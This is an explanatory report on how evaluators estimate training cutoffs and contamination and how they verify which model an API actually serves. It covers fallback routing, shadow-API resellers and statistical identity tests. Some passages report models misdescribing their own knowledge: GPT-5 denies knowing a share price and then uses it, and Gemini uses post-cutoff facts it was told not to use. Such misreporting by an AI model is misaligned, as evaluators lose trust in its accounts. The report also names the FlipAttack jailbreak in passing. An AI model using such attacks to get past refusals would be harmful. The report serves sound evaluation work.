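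Paleka and colleagues don't treat this as proof that GPT-4o had later training data. The model may have guessed the date, since news reports in October had already discussed a November visit. But the test shows that a stated cutoff can change which questions a model will answer. An evaluator who estimates a cutoff from behaviour should therefore repeat the test with a later date in the prompt.

Estimates of a model's cutoff also depend on the subject. Pęzik and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B's cutoff for news was September 2023, about two years later than the cutoff Qian and colleagues measured for economic facts. A model can correctly name the winner of an election but be unable to give that month's inflation rate. Jia therefore argues that evaluators should measure the cutoff on the same task as the test.

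### Can a model set aside what it knows?

Recent questions are scarce, so some evaluators want to use older ones. They either tell the model to answer as if it were an earlier date, or ask it which questions it can already answer and remove those. Qian and colleagues tested both methods on economic figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions, and neither worked reliably.

Telling GPT-5 to answer as of a date before each event cut the share of answers in which it claimed to already know the outcome from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%. The instruction changed how the model described its answers but not the information it had. In one example, GPT-5 denied knowing Intel's closing share price for January 2021, then picked the correct price, $55.51, from four options as its prediction.

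Removing the facts that GPT-5 labeled as known didn't solve the problem either. On questions about facts it had labeled as unknown, it scored 75% for the period its knowledge covered and 33% for the period after, not far above the 27% that guessing would give. The provider's date was a better guide in this case, because GPT-5's knowledge ended in the third quarter of 2024 and its stated cutoff is September 2024.

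*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) gives a similar example from forecasting. Gemini 2.5 Flash perfectly forecast the answer to a question about NATO from before its training cutoff by recalling ratification dates, although its instructions prohibited using such later knowledge. For a question of the same form from after its cutoff, it used a statistical estimate instead.

A more thorough solution is to train a model only on text from before a fixed date. Qian and colleagues tested 11 versions of such models, with cutoffs between 2014 and 2022. All of them scored close to chance on questions from before and after their cutoffs, so they are still too weak for this purpose.

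### Which date is safe to use?

The release date is the simplest safe cutoff, since a model can't have trained on a question that first appeared after its release. This holds only if the model doesn't change afterward. Anyone can verify that for a model with downloadable weights, but users of an online service depend on the provider to give each new version a new name.

The software around the model can also supply information from after the cutoff. Paleka and colleagues cite a report that the system prompt of Anthropic's Claude app mentioned the January 2025 US presidential inauguration, although the model's cutoff was November 2024. Jia notes that several services launched in 2026 turn on web search by default. An evaluator has to switch off search and check the system prompt. Otherwise, even questions from after the model's release may not be new to the system.

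Using the release date makes the test smaller. Claude Sonnet 4 came out four months after its declared cutoff, and GPT-OSS-120B came out 13 months after. In the example with ten problems a month for ten months, a four-month delay leaves 60 problems and a 13-month delay leaves none. A smaller test is less precise. At a true accuracy of 50%, the standard error, a measure of how much a score typically varies by chance, is 5 percentage points with 100 problems, 6.5 with 60 and 11 with 20. With 20 problems, an evaluator could replace a 12-point bias with nearly as much random error.

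As a compromise, Paleka and colleagues suggest skipping the first few months after the declared cutoff. This would have removed the whole error in the example. But they also observe that providers now release models sooner after the cutoff, so skipping a few months may be much the same as waiting for the release date.

Behavioural estimates are cheap enough to use as a check, since one of Jia's full audits cost $19 to $30 for a mid-priced model. Their precision varies. When Jia tried recall thresholds between 5% and 20%, the estimated cutoff moved by at most one month for nine of the 12 models, but by up to nine months for Kimi-K2.6. Changing the randomness of the model's answers moved another estimate by four months. Graders also make mistakes, and models sometimes guess right, but Pęzik and colleagues found these errors were too rare to hide a clear drop.

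A more basic limit is that these methods detect when a model's general knowledge fades, but the training data can include test questions from after that point. If a developer added a few thousand recent programming problems to the training data but very little recent news, an estimate based on news questions would be too early for a programming test. An estimate later than the declared date is therefore a reason to start the test period later, but an earlier estimate doesn't make it safe to include questions from before the declared date. Anthropic publishes one date for reliable knowledge and another for training data, which helps because the training-data date is the one that matters for contamination.

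### Does a steady score mean the test is clean?

A model that scores as well on new questions as on old ones may still have memorised the old ones. Zhang and colleagues tested whether comparing the two scores can reveal memorisation, using mathematics and physics papers from May 2023 to June 2025. A language model turned results from the papers into 1,643 questions that each needed several steps of reasoning. Eight models scored an average of 2.2 percentage points higher on questions from after their training cutoffs than on earlier ones.

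The researchers then made fill-in-the-blank questions from the papers' abstracts, and most scores on these fell after the cutoff. On one set of papers, Llama-3.1-405B dropped from 48% to 43%. On another, the drops were between 0.7 and 2.3 points. The papers might have been in the training data all along, with only the fill-in-the-blank questions close enough to the original wording to reveal it.

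LiveCodeBench gave a similar result. Zhang and colleagues had a model reword the benchmark's problems so that the same solutions still worked. On the original problems, GPT-4 and GPT-4o had scored clearly lower on those released after their cutoffs, but the drop was no longer clear on the reworded versions.

The strongest evidence comes from OLMo 2, a model whose developers publish its training data. Zhang and colleagues took 40 papers that were certainly in that data and estimated which training documents had most influenced the model's answers to questions based on them. The source paper ranked first 77.5% of the time for fill-in-the-blank questions, but only 17.5% of the time for reasoning questions. The sample is small and the model has only 7 billion parameters, but the result shows that comparing scores before and after the training cutoff can miss contamination when questions are based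 on papers in the training data.

Rewording may still help. If it stops a model from recognising a problem, the score becomes a better measure of ability even though the original leaked. But a steady score isn't evidence that the declared cutoff is correct, and a drop isn't conclusive either, as the changing mix of competitions in ProofBench shows.

### Declared training data

A declared list of training datasets can serve the same purpose as a declared training cutoff. The Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB) ranks embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that software can find passages with similar meanings. Its leaderboard gives models a "zero-shot" percentage, the share of the benchmark's tasks whose datasets the model did not train on. The leaderboard calculates this from the training datasets listed in the model's metadata, and the list comes largely from the model's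 authors.

Suppose a benchmark has 40 tasks, and a model was trained on the datasets behind ten of them. The correct label is 75% zero-shot. If the authors list only four of the ten, the label rises to 90%. The same tests run either way, but the model's high scores on the other six tasks now look like evidence that it can handle unfamiliar data. If readers compare only models above a certain percentage, the list also affects which models they include.

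Authors can leave out a dataset by accident. They may have started from another company's model without knowing everything it was trained on, or used a large collection that contains a benchmark dataset under another name. An incomplete list is harder to notice than a missing one because it still produces a precise percentage.

A model's release date doesn't rule out leaked questions, since a new model can train on a dataset that is years old. If the training data is public, as with OLMo 2, an evaluator can search it for the benchmark's datasets. Otherwise, the evaluator can write new examples of the same task and check whether the model's advantage over its competitors disappears on them.

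## Is the model behind an API the one it names?

Evaluators use a model's name to look up its cutoff date, list of training data and past scores, all of which belong to one version of the model. They therefore rely partly on the name when they choose tests, even if nobody thinks of it as a declaration. Most people reach large models through an API, where the name is just text and the operator can change the model behind it.

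### What a version name covers

If the name matches a version that someone has already tested, the evaluator may reuse the old results and run no new tests. If the name is new, the evaluator runs regression tests, which check whether the new version is worse at anything the old one did well. The name also determines which scores people compare on a leaderboard.

OpenAI's developer guidance, *Backward compatibility*, warns that the same prompt may work differently on two dated versions of GPT-4o. It advises developers to pin the version they use and run their own evaluations.

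Developers also apply results measured under one model name to another. Anthropic (2026) describes Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as two configurations of one new model. Anthropic ran its automated alignment assessment on Mythos 5 and inferred from the shared model that Fable 5 would behave similarly. That inference is reasonable for the model's tendencies but not for its hacking skill, because Fable 5 has safeguards that block most hacking requests.

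Some model names are meant to refer to different versions over time. OpenAI updated the version behind its `chat-latest` model on 24 June 2026 and again on 7 October. A score recorded for `chat-latest` at the start of June is therefore weak evidence of how the version customers got in November performs, although the name in the report is still correct.

An API can also serve a cheaper copy of a model under the same name. Quantisation stores a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, at lower precision, so the model needs less memory and costs less to run. The copy usually keeps the original's name, but some of its answers differ. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* that a reseller that charges for the full model has a direct incentive to serve a quantised or smaller one.

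A router can mix two models under one name. If it sends a share π of requests to a substitute, and the named model scores *a* and the substitute *b*, the expected score is

(1 − π)*a* + π*b*.

With *a* = 90%, *b* = 60% and π = 20%, the service scores 84%, which looks like the score of a single, slightly weaker model. The formula assumes that the router ignores what a request is about. If the router diverts requests on particular subjects, the overall score may barely change while the scores in those subjects change a lot.

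### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a router of this second kind. Classifiers, which are separate AI systems, screened requests for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When they flagged a request, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered it. Anthropic announced this at launch, told users whenever it happened, and said it happened in less than 5% of sessions.

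For the same model name, Anthropic's own apps switched models automatically, but its API returned a refusal unless the customer had turned fallback on. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that the response's `model` field identifies the model that answered, so a developer who requests `claude-fable-5` may see `claude-opus-4-8` there. In that case, an evaluator who records the requested name instead of the returned one will mislabel the result, even though the provider reported the model correctly.

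Evaluators can also misread the returned name. If the classifier triggers partway through a streamed answer, the start of the stream has already named Fable 5, and only later fields name the model that finished the answer. After one fallback, the API may also send later turns in the conversation straight to the weaker model for about an hour. Those turns lack the usual marker for a switch because no model declined them.

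Inspect, the evaluation harness of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), now records which model produced each answer. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* notes that a refusal without fallback typically scores zero, as a real failure does, unless the evaluator turns on an option that reports refusals as errors. Inspect's fallback setting works only on Anthropic's own API. On Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, the harness ignores the setting and gives a warning, so the same test can measure a different system depending on the platform.

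Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that, as a safeguard, Anthropic at first deliberately weakened the model's answers to requests about advanced AI development without notifying the user. The model's 319-page system card disclosed this limit, which the company estimated affected 0.03% of traffic. An outside evaluator testing the public model's skill at AI research could have recorded a low score with no refusal or change of model name to explain it.

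Researchers and developers objected strongly, and Anthropic reversed the policy within about a day. In a statement that Willison reproduces, the company said it had chosen hidden safeguards because it could target them more narrowly and ship them sooner, but that this was the wrong tradeoff. Flagged requests would now visibly go to Opus 4.8.

The system changed again without a change of name. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on 12 June after the US government applied export controls, and restored it on 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* compares results from before and after:

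| Test | June | July |
|---|---|---|
| APEX-SWE, connecting software systems | 61.33% | 59.33% |
| APEX-SWE, diagnosing faults from monitoring data | 69.67% | 50.33% |
| APEX-Agents, professional office work | 43.6% | 43.3% |

Mercor attributes the fall to the new classifier. That explanation fits the loss being almost entirely in debugging, but Mercor doesn't report how many of the failed tasks had gone to Opus 4.8. Either way, an evaluator who reused June's result because the model's name hadn't changed would have overstated the July service's debugging score by 19 points.

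One model name can cover different safeguards on the same day. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, an updated biology classifier reached Anthropic's own apps and platform on 6 August and was due to reach Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's services later.

### How should a leaderboard score a service like this?

Evaluators disagreed about whether Opus 4.8's answers should count towards Fable 5's score. Artificial Analysis (2026) counted them and ranked Fable 5 first on its Intelligence Index, a composite of ten benchmarks, with a score of 64.9. It disclosed that about 8% of tasks had involved fallback. Most of these were science questions.

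Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) also reports results with fallback on. As *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, explains, Vals AI published a second set of scores that counted every refusal as a failure. It did the same for the successor model in Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), where Claude Opus 5 was a fallback as well. The choice hardly affects a broad index but changes some individual results completely:

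| Test | Model | Fallback answers count | Fallback counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vals Index | Fable 5 | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | Fable 5 | 93.18% | 55.56% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, command-line tasks | Fable 5.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% |
| SRE Bench, keeping online services running | Fable 5.1 | 22.90% | 10.69% |

Fable 5 ranks second or 94th on GPQA Diamond, depending on the scoring rule. Nearly 38 points of the higher score came from questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 answered correctly. On SRE Bench, the percentages correspond to 60 and 28 successes out of 262 tasks, so a fallback model contributed to more than half of the successes credited to Fable 5.1.

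Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, used a third method and separately reported results for the tasks that Fable 5 had completed alone. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of these, close to the 23.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. With the tasks diverted to Opus 4.8 included, Fable 5 passed 22.0% and GPT-5.5 passed 24.0%. Excluding the diverted tasks removes Opus 4.8's contribution, but it also removes many science tasks, so the 22.8% covers a narrower range of tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation because Anthropic required 30-day retention of all prompts and the foundation didn't want to hand over its secret questions.

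*Claude's Benchmark Problems* argues that a score measured without the classifiers describes a model the public can't use, while a score measured with them describes a service that Anthropic can retune at any time. Both points are right, but the scores are still useful. A customer who has fallback turned on needs the blended score, and a developer who hasn't turned it on needs the one that counts refusals as failures. Someone assessing the damage stolen weights could do needs results for the model without its safeguards. Publishing any of these scores under the name "Fable 5" alone is a mistake. Artificial Analysis now labels its Fable 5.1 entries "Default Fallback".

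### Unofficial resellers

Anthropic disclosed its routing, but many resellers don't disclose theirs. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied what these resellers deliver. Official APIs can be expensive, and some are unavailable in countries such as China, Russia and Iran. This has created a market for what the researchers call shadow APIs, which are services that sell access to well-known models through their own accounts and don't document where they get it. The definition excludes Microsoft's Azure and routers that disclose their suppliers.

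The researchers began with papers with published code from two 2024 conferences, ICLR and ACL. Of 92 projects that called a language model through an API, 21 used at least one shadow API. The researchers then searched the code-hosting site GitHub for the web addresses of those shadow APIs, collected new addresses from the projects they found, and repeated the search until nothing new appeared. They identified 17 services and 187 papers, of which 116 had passed peer review. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the services, and four have since closed.

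From September to December 2025, the team tested three popular services, which it calls A, E and H. Each sold the same eight models, giving 24 endpoints to compare with the official APIs. The largest and most consistent drop was for Gemini 2.5 Flash on MedQA, a set of questions from US medical licensing exams. It scored 83.82% through Google's API and about 37% through each of the three services. On a legal reasoning test, it lost 40 to 43 points.

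The evidence suggests that all three services ran the real Gemini 2.5 Flash, even though this looks like a case of a fake model. The researchers used a fingerprinting tool, which compares a service's answers to selected prompts with those of known models, and it identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three. They suspect that the resellers turned off or sharply reduced the model's reasoning to save money, but they couldn't confirm this from outside. The three services also agreed with Google's answers on almost the same share of medical questions, between 49.57% and 49.65%, which suggests a shared cause, perhaps a common supplier.

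Zhang and colleagues therefore keep two findings apart. A difference in accuracy, speed or safety shows that a service doesn't reproduce the official one, which could result from unstable routing, changed settings or cut-off prompts. They report evidence of substitution only when the fingerprint matches a specific other model. Eleven of the 24 endpoints met that condition:

| Model sold | Closest match | Services |
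|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | A, E |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | H |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma-2-9B | H |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | A, H |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | A |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | A |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | H |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | A, E |

The first four rows, with six endpoints, are consistent with a seller supplying a cheaper or weaker model. The last three rows, with four endpoints, show a larger or newer model than the customer ordered, which a seller trying to cut costs has little reason to provide. In those cases, a supplier may have redirected an old name to a newer model, or the fingerprint may be wrong.

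The GPT-5 result is also puzzling. GLM-4-9B is a small open model, but the two endpoints whose fingerprints matched it scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 on AIME 2025, a hard mathematics competition. A model of that size should have done far worse. The services may have sent only some requests to the small model, or the fingerprinting may have misidentified GPT-5.

The researchers checked the tool on six endpoints of their own, three honest and three with a known substitute. It wrongly flagged an honest endpoint in 3% of tests. At that rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so chance alone is a poor explanation for eleven flags. But the false alarm rate may be higher for real resellers. Miao and colleagues found that changed settings can make an unmodified model fail their own identity test. A reseller that adds a hidden instruction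 for a harmless reason could look like one that swaps models.

Ordinary benchmarks can also miss a substitution. Qwen2.5-7B, the apparent stand-in for GPT-4o-mini, scored 42.93% on GPQA when the researchers tested it directly, close to the real GPT-4o-mini's 44.61%. Only AIME separated them clearly, with 3.33% for Qwen2.5-7B and 14.44% for GPT-4o-mini. A benchmark can also show a difference that a fingerprint misses. Gemini 2.5 Pro through service A matched its fingerprint but lost 40 points on AIME.

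Safety evaluators who test a model only through a reseller could judge it safer or less safe than it is. With FlipAttack, a technique that scrambles a harmful request to get past a model's refusals, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had a harmfulness score of 0.90 out of 1 on the official API and about 0.67 through the resellers. With a different attack, GPT-5-mini scored 0.04 through service A and 0.02 on the official API.

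The 187 papers lack good evidence of which model produced their results, but the study doesn't show that they are wrong. It tested three of the 17 services, after most of the papers had appeared, and didn't rerun any paper's experiments. The researchers don't accuse the papers' authors of misconduct. They use "deceptive model claim" for a mismatch between the advertised name and the fingerprint, whatever the operator intended.

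### Llama 4 Maverick and Reflection 70B

A developer can also submit one model for testing and release another under nearly the same name. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick. A version named "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" took second place on LMArena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that many users assumed this version was the public release.

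The Maverick model that Meta entered on LMArena was not the version it released. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena called the entry "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), these showed longer, more heavily formatted answers. LMArena also added the released version to the leaderboard and changed its policies to reinforce "fair, reproducible evaluations". The released version ranked below several older models, and a user's post in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* put it in 32nd place.

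LMArena's statement confirms that the two versions were different, but it is only an allegation that Meta meant to deceive anyone. Despite its headline, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledges that Meta had labelled the model as experimental and that LMArena's rules didn't specifically forbid customised versions. Meta said it was experimenting with different variants and had optimised this one for chat. The label was accurate, but it didn't make clear that the score belonged to a model readers couldn't download.

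Researchers who studied the leaderboard soon afterwards argued that the problem was wider. In an account reposted by the Nexa Center, they counted as many as 27 Meta models in private testing on the site in one month before the Llama 4 release. They also said there was no guarantee that a listed version matched the public API. LMArena called their framing misleading and said it published scores only for the model a provider releases.

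In an earlier case, Matt Shumer, head of the AI company HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B in September 2024 as the world's top open-source model. Artificial Analysis tested the weights released for download and got results well below his. It then received access to a private API, where scores were higher but still below the announced ones, and said it couldn't verify which model it was testing. Shumer blamed a faulty upload of the weights.

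Some users alleged that the private service was passing requests to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, partly because it sometimes called itself Claude. Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied the training data, denied this in a post-mortem the following month and attributed some of the inflated scores to a bug in his evaluation code. The gap between the service and the weights is well documented, but outsiders never established which model was behind the service.

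### Why a model's answer about its name is weak evidence

Krishna and Jain found that some models misname themselves, so the name "Claude" was not necessarily the clear sign of substitution that Reflection's critics took it to be. A wrong name is evidence of substitution only if the genuine model rarely gives it. An evaluator can check this by asking the official service the same question many times with the same settings.

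A name that matches the advertised model proves even less, because the operator can supply it. Miao and colleagues explain that a reseller can edit the answer before the customer sees it or insert a hidden prompt, which might tell a cheap model to call itself GPT-5.

When an evaluator asks a model which family it belongs to, a correct answer is stronger evidence if a substitute would rarely give it. Suppose the evaluator thinks a service is equally likely to be running the named model or a substitute, and the named model gives its family name 98% of the time. If a substitute without a hidden prompt gives that name 5% of the time, one correct answer raises the probability that the service is honest from 50% to 95%. If a hidden prompt makes the substitute give the name 95% of the time, the probability rises only to 51%. The question can therefore help detect a substitute, but not when the seller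 has prompted it to give the expected name.

Asking a model its name also misses substitutions within a family. DeepSeek-Reasoner and DeepSeek-Chat can both correctly answer "DeepSeek", and a quantised copy can correctly give the same name as the original. The `model` field in an API response is also limited as evidence, because its reliability depends on who fills it in. On Anthropic's own service, the company that chose the model fills in the field, so it is good evidence of which model answered, but a reseller can write any name there.

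## How can an evaluator test a claim of model identity?

A language model's weights determine the probability of each word it might produce, so each model has its own pattern of answers. An evaluator with a trusted copy of the named model can send the same prompts to the copy and to the service, and check whether both sets of answers could have come from the same model. This evidence doesn't depend on the name in the API response or on the model's statements about its identity.

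### How the test works

The null hypothesis is that the service and a trusted copy of the model have the same distribution of answers to the test prompts. The evaluator collects answers from both, computes a single number that grows with the difference between the two sets, and rejects the null hypothesis if that number exceeds a cutoff. To set the cutoff, the evaluator can repeatedly compare two batches of answers from the trusted copy and find the value that the number exceeds in only 5% of those comparisons.

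The test's false-alarm rate, here 5%, is how often it rejects a service that is running the model it claims to run. Its power is how often it rejects a service that is running something else. Passing a test with 30% power is weak evidence that the claim is true, because seven in ten substitutions would also pass.

### Model equality testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, built such a test on a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). If the service runs the named model, an answer from the service should resemble an answer from the trusted copy about as much as two answers from the same source resemble each other. Their preferred measure of resemblance counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token, a word or piece of a word. The statistic is

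average resemblance within the copy's answers + average resemblance within the service's answers − 2 × average resemblance between the two.

Suppose the copy answers "red fox ran" and "red fox sat", and the service answers "red dog ran" and "red dog sat". The two answers from each source match in two word positions. The four pairs across sources match in two, one, one and two positions, an average of 1.5. The statistic is 2 + 2 − (2 × 1.5) = 1.

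To test whether the observed value of 1 is unusually large, the evaluator can shuffle the answers and divide them again. Four answers can form two pairs in three ways, which give values of 1, 1 and −2. Two of the three are as large as the observed value, so these answers provide no evidence of a difference. A real audit needs many more answers.

Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts that asked for continuations of Wikipedia passages in five languages, and compared about ten answers per prompt from the system under test with about ten from the reference model. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median power of 77.4% against copies that were quantised or carried a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words. Complete swaps to another model were easier to detect. Even when the test compared characters instead of tokens, which is harder, it caught every swap between different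 model families, but only about 75% of swaps between some Llama models.

When Gao and colleagues audited commercial services, they accepted either the full-precision or the 16-bit version of each Llama model as matching a service's claim. The test flagged a service only if its answers differed from those of both versions, which happened for 11 of 31 endpoints. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

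A flag doesn't prove that the service runs a different model or performs much worse. One company's Llama-3 8B was about as far from the trusted copy as GPT-3.5 Turbo, but unusual settings could have caused that distance. The distance between two services was only moderately related to the difference in their coding scores.

### The rank-based uniformity test

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, asked whether the service's answers are as typical of the named model as the model's own answers. Their test has four steps:

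1. Send a prompt once to the service and 100 times to a local copy of the named model.
2. Score all 101 answers with the local copy. At each position, the copy ranks every possible token from most to least likely. An answer's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks. If the ranks are 1, 1, 3 and 10, the score is (0 + 0 + 1.10 + 2.30) / 4 = 0.85.
3. Find the share of the copy's 100 answers that score below the service's answer, breaking ties at random. If 83 do, the service's answer has a rank of 0.83.
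4. Repeat for 100 prompts and check whether the ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should if the service runs the same model.

The last step uses the Cramér–von Mises statistic. With *n* ranks sorted from smallest to largest as *r*₁ to *r*ₙ, it is

1/(12*n*) + Σ ((2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*ᵢ)².

With four prompts, perfectly even ranks would be 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Observed ranks of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 give a statistic of 0.02. Ranks of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give 0.61, above the 5% cutoff of a little under 0.5. In this second case, all four answers contain less likely tokens than most of the copy's own answers.

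This test needs only one answer per prompt from the service, and the prompts can be ordinary user messages, so an audit is harder to recognise. Zhu and colleagues replaced part of a service with a 4-bit copy of Gemma-2-9B, varying the share replaced from 0% to 100%. Averaged over all shares, the test's power was 0.39, compared with 0.21 for the MMD test. Neither test could detect an 8-bit copy, with average power of about 0.05 and 0.04, roughly what false alarms alone would produce.

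The rank test is also less sensitive to formatting than the MMD test. On one service's Mistral-7B, the MMD test raised an alarm every time, and the rank test only 19% of the time. Zhu and colleagues found that the service left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. With the space restored, the MMD test's alarm rate fell to 21%.

### What if only 10% of requests go to another model?

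If a router sends 10% of requests to a substitute model, an evaluator who sends 200 prompts will get about 20 answers from it, usually between 12 and 28. Many of them will look normal, because different models often give similar answers.

Suppose an evaluator collects 200 answers, 20 of which come from a substitute model, and scores how surprising each answer is to the named model. Scores for genuine answers follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Of the 20 substituted answers, 12 score like genuine ones and eight score 4. The average over all 200 rises by 8 × 4 / 200 = 0.16. Chance typically moves this average by about 0.07, so 0.16 would stand out if the evaluator knew the exact average for an honest service.

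In practice, average scores vary even when providers are honest. A provider that sets a slightly higher temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, might raise every score by 0.3. A test that tolerates this shift will miss a shift of 0.16. Counting extreme answers works better, because the substitution puts eight answers in 200 above a score of 3, while the temperature change would put fewer than one there.

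Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, turned this idea into a test. A local copy of the named model reads each answer and calculates the surprisal of every token, the negative logarithm of its probability. From the total, the test subtracts the surprisal that the model would expect on average, then divides by the standard deviation:

*z* = Σ(*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ) / √(Σ*σ*ₜ²),

where *s*ₜ is the surprisal of token *t*, and *H*ₜ and *σ*ₜ² are its expected value and variance. An answer with a large *z* contains tokens that the named model would rarely choose.

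The test then finds the temperature at which the whole batch's scores sum as close to zero as possible. Using this fitted temperature removes most of the shift caused by an honest provider's settings, but a few substituted answers barely change its value. In one set of audits, replacing 10% of the answers moved it only from 0.50 to 0.57. Finally, the test counts the answers with a *z* above 3.

To set the cutoff, Mei and colleagues generated answers under 16 to 19 honest configurations, with different temperatures, system prompts, precisions and repetition penalties. For each configuration, they found the count that only 5% of audits exceeded, and used the largest of these counts as the cutoff. The cutoff ranged from five to eight answers out of 200, depending on the model and answer length.

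The test had a false-alarm rate of at most 0.069 on each of 26 ordinary endpoints for Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. When real answers from other models made up 10% of a batch, the test's power to detect them with 200 requests was at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings, with a median of 0.99. An audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one GPU.

The three weakest results, and one of 0.69, all involved the same substitute, Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the named model:

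| Answers | Where the substitute ran | 10% replaced, 200 requests | 10% replaced, 400 requests | 25% replaced, 200 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 tokens | Another provider | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Up to 30 tokens | Developer's platform | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Up to 400 tokens | Another provider | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Up to 400 tokens | Developer's platform | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

On long answers, the test usually detected the old release when one provider served it, but almost never when the developer served it. The test's power therefore depends on the substitute's settings as well as its weights. This is a serious gap for evaluators because serving an old version under a new name is a likely form of substitution.

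In the same study, the MMD and rank tests had no power against 10% substitution once Mei and colleagues set the tests' cutoffs to allow for the same honest configurations. That comparison used short answers, and the main version of the MMD test used only two answers per prompt instead of the usual ten. A separate check on Qwen with ten answers also found no power, even with 25% of the answers replaced.

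### Why honest services fail

The null hypothesis *P* = *Q* compares a service with the named model in one configuration. An honest provider may add a system prompt, change the temperature, turn reasoning off or run the model with different software. Any of these can change the answers even though the weights are the same.

*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of the system prompt alone. The researchers kept five small models unchanged and added a single space, a short sentence or a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens. The single space made the MMD test reject three of the five models, and the customer-service prompt made the rank test reject all five.

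A service often reports how many tokens it received, and an evaluator can compare this number with a local count of the same message. Wang and colleagues did this for 75 endpoints and found that 44% departed from the model's official chat template, the standard text placed around a user's message. Some of those endpoints had hidden system prompts.

A model developer's own endpoint can fail a test of the model's identity. When Mei and colleagues removed the repetition penalties from their list of honest configurations, their test flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits that used short answers. With the penalties included, the rate was at most 3.5%. The test also flagged an endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. That endpoint was not among the 26 ordinary ones, so the figure of 0.069 doesn't apply to services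 like it.

Miao and colleagues use a much simpler test. They ask a service to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, and compare how often it picks each option with how often the official service does. An unmodified model can also fail this test. DeepSeek Flash failed at least 99% of audits when they told it to answer in lowercase or in a set data format.

Collecting more answers makes these false accusations more frequent, because if a system prompt has changed the distribution, *P* = *Q* is false and a test is more likely to reject it with a larger sample. The evaluator instead needs to test the hypothesis that the service runs the named model in some permitted configuration.

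### Does the choice of tools identify a model?

AgentProv, the test by Wang and colleagues, uses a model's choice of tools to check its identity, rather than the wording of its answers. The evaluator gives the model a task and several tools that would do the job equally well, such as three calendar tools with different names. The tools appear in random order and have descriptions of similar length. The evaluator repeats each of 20 tasks 50 times, then compares how often the model picks each tool with how often a trusted copy of the claimed model does.

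AgentProv told apart all 630 pairs of 36 different model versions, but so did the MMD and rank tests. Its advantage was that it raised fewer false alarms when Wang and colleagues added system prompts. They also ran all three tests on nine live services:

| What they tested | Rejected by MMD test | Rejected by rank test | Rejected by AgentProv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged models with added system prompts (15 tests) | 10 | 8 | 1 |
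| Live services with signs of a hidden prompt (5) | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Live services without such signs (4) | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Every rejection in the first row is an error, but in the other two rows, nobody outside the companies knows which model was running. For the services with hidden prompts, the text tests most likely reacted to the prompts. But both text tests also rejected a Qwen3-8B service with no sign of a hidden prompt, while AgentProv accepted it. The service may have had harmless differences in its settings, or a change to the model that didn't affect its choice of tools.

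AgentProv is weak against partial substitution. When half of the requests for GPT-4o went to GPT-4o-mini, the service passed its audit. A service sold as GPT-5.4 also passed with 60% of its requests going to GPT-5.4-mini. These audits used about 1,000 requests. API-TAIL needed a fifth as many to detect most 10% substitutions, although the two studies used different models.

### Testing every permitted configuration

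*CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes the permitted configurations part of the claim. It tests coding agents, whose providers often control the reasoning mode, system prompt and sampling settings. For each model, it lists six to nine configurations that an honest provider might use, based on public documentation. The evaluator runs the genuine model in each configuration, compares the service with all of them, and rejects the claim only if none fits.

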